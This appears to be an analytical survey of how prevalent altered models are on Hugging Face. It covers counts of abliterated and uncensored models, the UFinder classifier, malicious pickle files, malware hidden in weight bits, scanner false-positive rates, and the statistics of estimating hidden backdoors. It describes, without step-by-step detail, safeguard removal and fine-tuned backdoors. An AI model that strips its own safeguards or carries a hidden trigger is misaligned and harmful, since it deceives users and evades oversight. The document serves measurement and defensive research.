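*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched Hugging Face for 18 terms in models' names, tags and descriptions. The terms included "uncensored", "jailbreak", "unsafe", "unlock", "freed", "roleplay" and "abliterat", which matches both "abliterated" and "abliteration". Excluding models that don't generate text, the search found 8,608 repositories as of 9 September 2025. Hugging Face hosted more than 2 million models at the time, so these made up at most 0.43% of the total.

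The number of separate alterations is probably much lower. More than half of the repositories contain GGUF files, a format for running models on home computers, and 1,593 of them belong to one account that appears to convert models in bulk. One altered model can therefore appear several times in different formats. Some search terms also match models without this kind of alteration, since a model made for role-play may still refuse harmful requests.

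To test whether the labels matched the models' behavior, Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models and 5 unmodified ones. GPT-5 classified whether each answer complied, and its classifications matched a human reader's on 99.7% of 300 answers. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones.

This is good evidence that the tested models had weaker safeguards, but it doesn't show what share of the 8,608 had them, because Sokhansanj's program selected models that already looked altered and favoured large and recent ones. Compliance alone isn't a reliable sign of modification. One unmodified model, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four unmodified models complied with 18% or fewer.

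### Ten times as many abliterated models

Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The whole site also grew, from about 700,000 models in June 2024, according to *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), to more than 2 million by September 2025. The abliterated share therefore grew much less than the tenfold rise in numbers, from about 0.09% to roughly 0.3% at most.

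The starting figure is low partly because the technique was new. Stokel-Walker traces it to a paper published in 2024, so the count for that year covers its first months of use. Since then, a tool called Heretic has automated the process. Michigan Public reports that the tool needs two lines of instructions and can finish in a few minutes.

Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 models for July 2026, based on three common tags. That is fewer than Sokhansanj found ten months earlier, but the two counts don't show whether the number fell, because Sokhansanj used many more terms and also searched names and descriptions.

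Counts of current listings also omit deleted models, but Casper and colleagues note that nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. Hugging Face bans models designed to produce malicious code or break into systems, but a model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for either. In October 2026 the site removed a copy of GLM-5.3 whose uploader advertised it for "offensive cyber", while other abliterated models from the same account stayed online.

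### Searching for models that don't announce themselves

Lin and colleagues wanted to find the uncensored models behind criminal services, including those whose descriptions don't mention missing safeguards. Testing every model was impractical. At ten minutes to install each one, 700,000 models would take a single machine 13 years. They built a classifier called UFinder instead, which uses the documentation of a model and its relatives:

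1. Collect 17,104 language models and the 1,309 datasets linked to them.
2. Connect each model to the models and datasets from which its developer made it, and connect each dataset to its own sources.
3. Convert each item's description and recorded origins into a list of 4,096 numbers.
4. Train a neural network on 2,436 labelled models and 171 labelled datasets. For each item, the network combines its numbers with those of its neighbours, giving more weight to the neighbours that help prediction most.
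5. Use the network to label the remaining items.

For example, the description of a model called ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B doesn't say whether it has safeguards, but it names a training dataset known to contain harmful content. This suggests the model is uncensored.

On labelled models left out of its training, UFinder was right 98.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for keyword matching. UFinder labelled 11,598 of the 17,104 models as uncensored.

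To check the results, Lin and colleagues ran 84 of the models labelled uncensored and 22 labelled censored on 55 harmful requests each. A program searched the answers for 227 typical refusal phrases, and two language models scored how harmful the answers were. The models labelled uncensored answered without refusing 69% of the time on average, and those labelled censored did so 23% of the time. The researchers report that all 84 were uncensored.

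If the 84 models were a random sample, up to 3.5% of the models found, or about 400, could be wrong. The true bound is probably higher, because the researchers drew 12 models from each of four groups, based on how developers had made them, and added the base models of those 48. With only 48 random draws, the bound would be about 6%, or 700 models.

### What each search misses

UFinder's result depends more on labels than it seems to. Of its 17,104 candidates, 15,732 came from searches for terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW". Two security specialists could also tell from the developers' documentation how 98% of the models it found had been made uncensored. UFinder did find models that a simple keyword rule would misjudge, but few of them seem to have been well hidden.

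The choice of training examples may also have made the task easier. The uncensored examples carried an "uncensored" tag or came from a directory of such models, while the censored ones came from companies and non-profits that described their safety training. UFinder may therefore have learned partly to distinguish official documentation from hobbyists' notes. Ordinary fine-tunes by individuals, which are common on Hugging Face, would have been a harder test.

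Both kinds of search depend on what uploaders write. A keyword search misses any model that lacks the keywords. A classifier can extend the search to relatives of labelled models, but it has no examples of models whose uploaders conceal their modifications. One classifier, UFinder, even missed a model with "uncensored" in its name because the model had no description and no recorded parent.

Starting from keywords reduces false alarms. If UFinder scanned 2 million models, 10,000 of them uncensored, with the error rates from its tests, it would correctly flag about 9,900 models and wrongly flag about 23,000. Only 30% of its flags would be correct. But a keyword search leaves out the models that are most important to examine when looking for unlabelled ones.

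The figure of 11,598 also isn't a count of modified models, because Lin and colleagues' definition of "uncensored" includes original releases that never had safeguards, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1 and GPT-J-6B. Their method would not reveal that Huynh and Hardouin's copy of GPT-J-6B was modified to give the wrong name for the first man on the moon.

### Code hidden in model files

Repositories routinely scan uploads for malicious code, which is a different problem from altered weights. Some file formats can hold instructions as well as numbers. A pickle file, a common format for PyTorch models, can run a program as soon as someone loads the model. For these scans, a model counts as modified only if its files contain malicious code, whether or not someone has changed its weights.

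In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) describe an upload presented as a Qwen2 model, which would need about 300 megabytes of weights. Its main file was only 10.2 kilobytes and contained a command meant to give a remote attacker control of the user's computer. People downloaded it 108 times in three days. Weight analysis can't reveal this kind of attack, and a code scanner can't find a backdoor planted by fine-tuning, because that backdoor consists only of numbers.

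Malware can also be hidden in the weights themselves. In *Model X-Ray*, Gilkarov and Dubin (2024) replaced the last few bits of each weight with pieces of a malicious program. Overwriting the last 8 bits of a 32-bit weight changes its value by less than one part in 30,000, so the model behaves almost exactly as before. Gilkarov and Dubin found no public collection of models attacked this way and had to make their own, so their work doesn't show how common such attacks are.

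### False alarms reported by scanning companies

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files, including commercial ones from JFrog and Protect AI. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* acknowledges that code in model files is not always malicious. The two companies, which both sell scanners, provide more detailed figures.

JFrog (2025) examined all the models that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" because of pickle scans and judged more than 96% of them harmless. Many contained getattr, a Python function that attackers can misuse but that ordinary machine-learning software also needs. Another 28,000 models, including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month, had the milder label "suspicious". Existing scanners gave this label to any model with a Lambda layer, a component that can run Python code, without examining the code.

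JFrog had a commercial reason to publicise other scanners' mistakes, and its announcement confuses two quantities. It says in one place that 96% of the flags are false and in another that JFrog's own scanner eliminates 96% of the false positives. If 500 of 1,000 flags were false and JFrog's scanner removed 480 of them, it would have eliminated 96% of the false positives, but only 50% of the flags would have been false. A JFrog press release repeats the second claim and adds that the company found 25 previously unknown malicious models.

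Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that the company had scanned 1.41 million repositories by April 2025 and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. If each model had its own repository, 3.7% of repositories had at least one issue. An earlier Protect AI scan of more than 400,000 models found functions that run code in 3,354 of them, or about 0.8%. Hugging Face's own scans had not marked 1,347 of these as unsafe.

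These numbers don't measure how many models are malicious, because Protect AI treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, regardless of intent. Many flags that JFrog would call false positives are correct by Protect AI's definition. That definition is reasonable for a company that wants to block all unexpected code, but it also gives a scanner vendor a larger number to advertise.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) independently tested the JFrog and Protect AI scanners and found that both flagged harmless Lambda layers. JFrog's labelled them "unsafe", a stronger label than Protect AI's, although JFrog had criticised other scanners for the same kind of mistake. Hugging Face displays the most severe label that any of its scanners gives. This catches attacks that only one scanner detects, but one false positive is enough to flag a harmless model.

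### Independent tests of file scanners

In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) tested three open-source scanners on files they had built. ModelAudit caught all 70 kinds of malicious file but also flagged 60 of 65 harmless kinds, mostly because these used unusual loading instructions. ModelScan finished scanning only 67 of the 135 kinds, but it classified all of those correctly. Its unfinished scans included 48 of the 70 malicious kinds, so a repository that treated an unfinished scan as a pass would have let most of the attacks through.

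Ali and Case's ModelShield loads and runs each model in isolation and monitors its system calls. It raises an alarm only for a harmful sequence of actions, such as reading a password file and then sending about the same amount of data over the internet. The table compares ModelShield with four scanners that read files without running them.

| Scanner | Harmless files flagged (of 252) | Malicious files caught (of 84) | Caught among ModelShield's 41 finds |
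|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 16 | 75 | 12 |
| PickleScan | 16 | 79 | 23 |
| ModelAudit | 91 | 82 | 38 |
| Fickling | 252 | 2 | 33 |
| ModelShield | 0 | 47 | 41 |

ModelShield had no false alarms in this test, but it missed 37 of the 84 malicious files. Most of the missed files ran harmless code, such as code that printed a message. Whether they should count as misses depends on whether "malicious" means running unexpected code or causing damage.

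The last column covers the 41 malicious models that ModelShield found in a scan of 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, a rate of about 1 in 2,600. ModelShield has a perfect score in that column only because the column is limited to models it found. Ali and Case describe two of the 41 as real-world malware, so the rate of serious attacks may be closer to 1 in 50,000. ModelShield found no malicious models among 30,000 on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle.

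Most alarms that ordinary scanners raise on an arbitrary upload should therefore be false, and Ali and Case checked this. At least one of the four file-reading scanners flagged 565 of 10,000 of the Hugging Face models. Manual inspection confirmed only 8 of the 565 as malicious, a precision of 1.4%.

The other 557 flags give the four scanners a combined false positive rate of 5.6%. This supports JFrog's claim that nearly all flags are false, though Ali and Case also had their own system to promote.

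### Checking a scanner by sampling

An inspector can check a scanner by taking separate random samples of flagged and unflagged models and examining them with a slower, more reliable method. The inspector can then estimate the scanner's precision from the flagged sample and how many modified models it misses from the unflagged one.

The unflagged sample is much less informative when prevalence is low. In the earlier example of a million models, the detector flagged 10,940, of which 950 were modified, and missed another 50. A sample of 500 flagged models would contain about 43 modified ones, enough to estimate precision to within about 2.5 percentage points. A sample of 500 unflagged models would have a 97.5% chance of containing none. The inspector would have to examine about 20,000 unflagged models to expect to find one that was modified.

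Finding no misses in 500 unflagged models therefore gives little information about the true positive rate. This result is consistent with up to 0.6% of the unflagged models, or about 5,900, being modified. If the detector had caught 950 modified models and missed 5,900, its true positive rate would be 14% instead of 95%.

The inspector is more likely to find malicious models that a scanner missed by checking those that another scanner has flagged. Ali and Case did this with the 565 models that the file-reading scanners flagged. ModelShield had caught five of the eight malicious ones. Of the three it missed, two crashed before their code could run, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing harmful with it.

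If ModelShield also caught five-eighths of the malicious models in the whole scan, the 41 it found imply a total of about 66, or 1 in 1,600. Because that rate is based on only eight models, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 24% to 91%, and the total could be from about 45 to 167. This range excludes malicious models that every scanner missed.

Ali and Case also used GPT-5.5 to check the activity records of 10,000 models that ModelShield had passed, and confirmed one more malicious model by manual review. GPT-5.5 also raised false alarms. The records covered only what a model did while running, so GPT-5.5 would probably have missed a malicious file that crashed before its code ran. The 10,000 may therefore include other malicious models that both methods missed.

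By this standard, the other surveys are incomplete. JFrog's review of "unsafe" models measures false alarms but not misses. Lin and colleagues tested some models labelled as censored, but these were the base models of the ones they had found, not a random sample. Outside the keyword search, Sokhansanj tested only the five original models.

### The prevalence of hidden backdoors

No survey appears to have measured how many models in a public repository have a hidden backdoor in their weights. The counts of uncensored models cover a change that uploaders usually advertise, and the file scans cover code, so neither can be used to estimate the number of backdoors. The rate of one modified model in a thousand used in earlier examples is therefore still an assumption for backdoors.

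A survey would need a detector with a known false positive rate on ordinary uploads. The adapter detectors have been tested on too few varied clean models to establish that rate. A cautious detector may also do little to narrow the search. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored", but it labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". A reviewer who investigated every flagged model would have to examine all 22.

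Suppose researchers drew 3,000 models at random and one in a thousand had a backdoor. The sample would contain about three backdoored models, and a detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 30 clean ones. If only one model in 10,000 had a backdoor, the sample would have a 74% chance of containing none. The researchers could use the Rogan-Gladen correction to recover the prevalence from the share flagged only if they knew the false positive rate very precisely.

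Manual review could confirm some of the flags, for example by finding a trigger and showing that it changes the model's behaviour but not its parent's. It couldn't reliably clear the rest, because a failed search doesn't prove there is no trigger. A random survey could therefore establish a minimum number of backdoored models, but not yet a trustworthy maximum.
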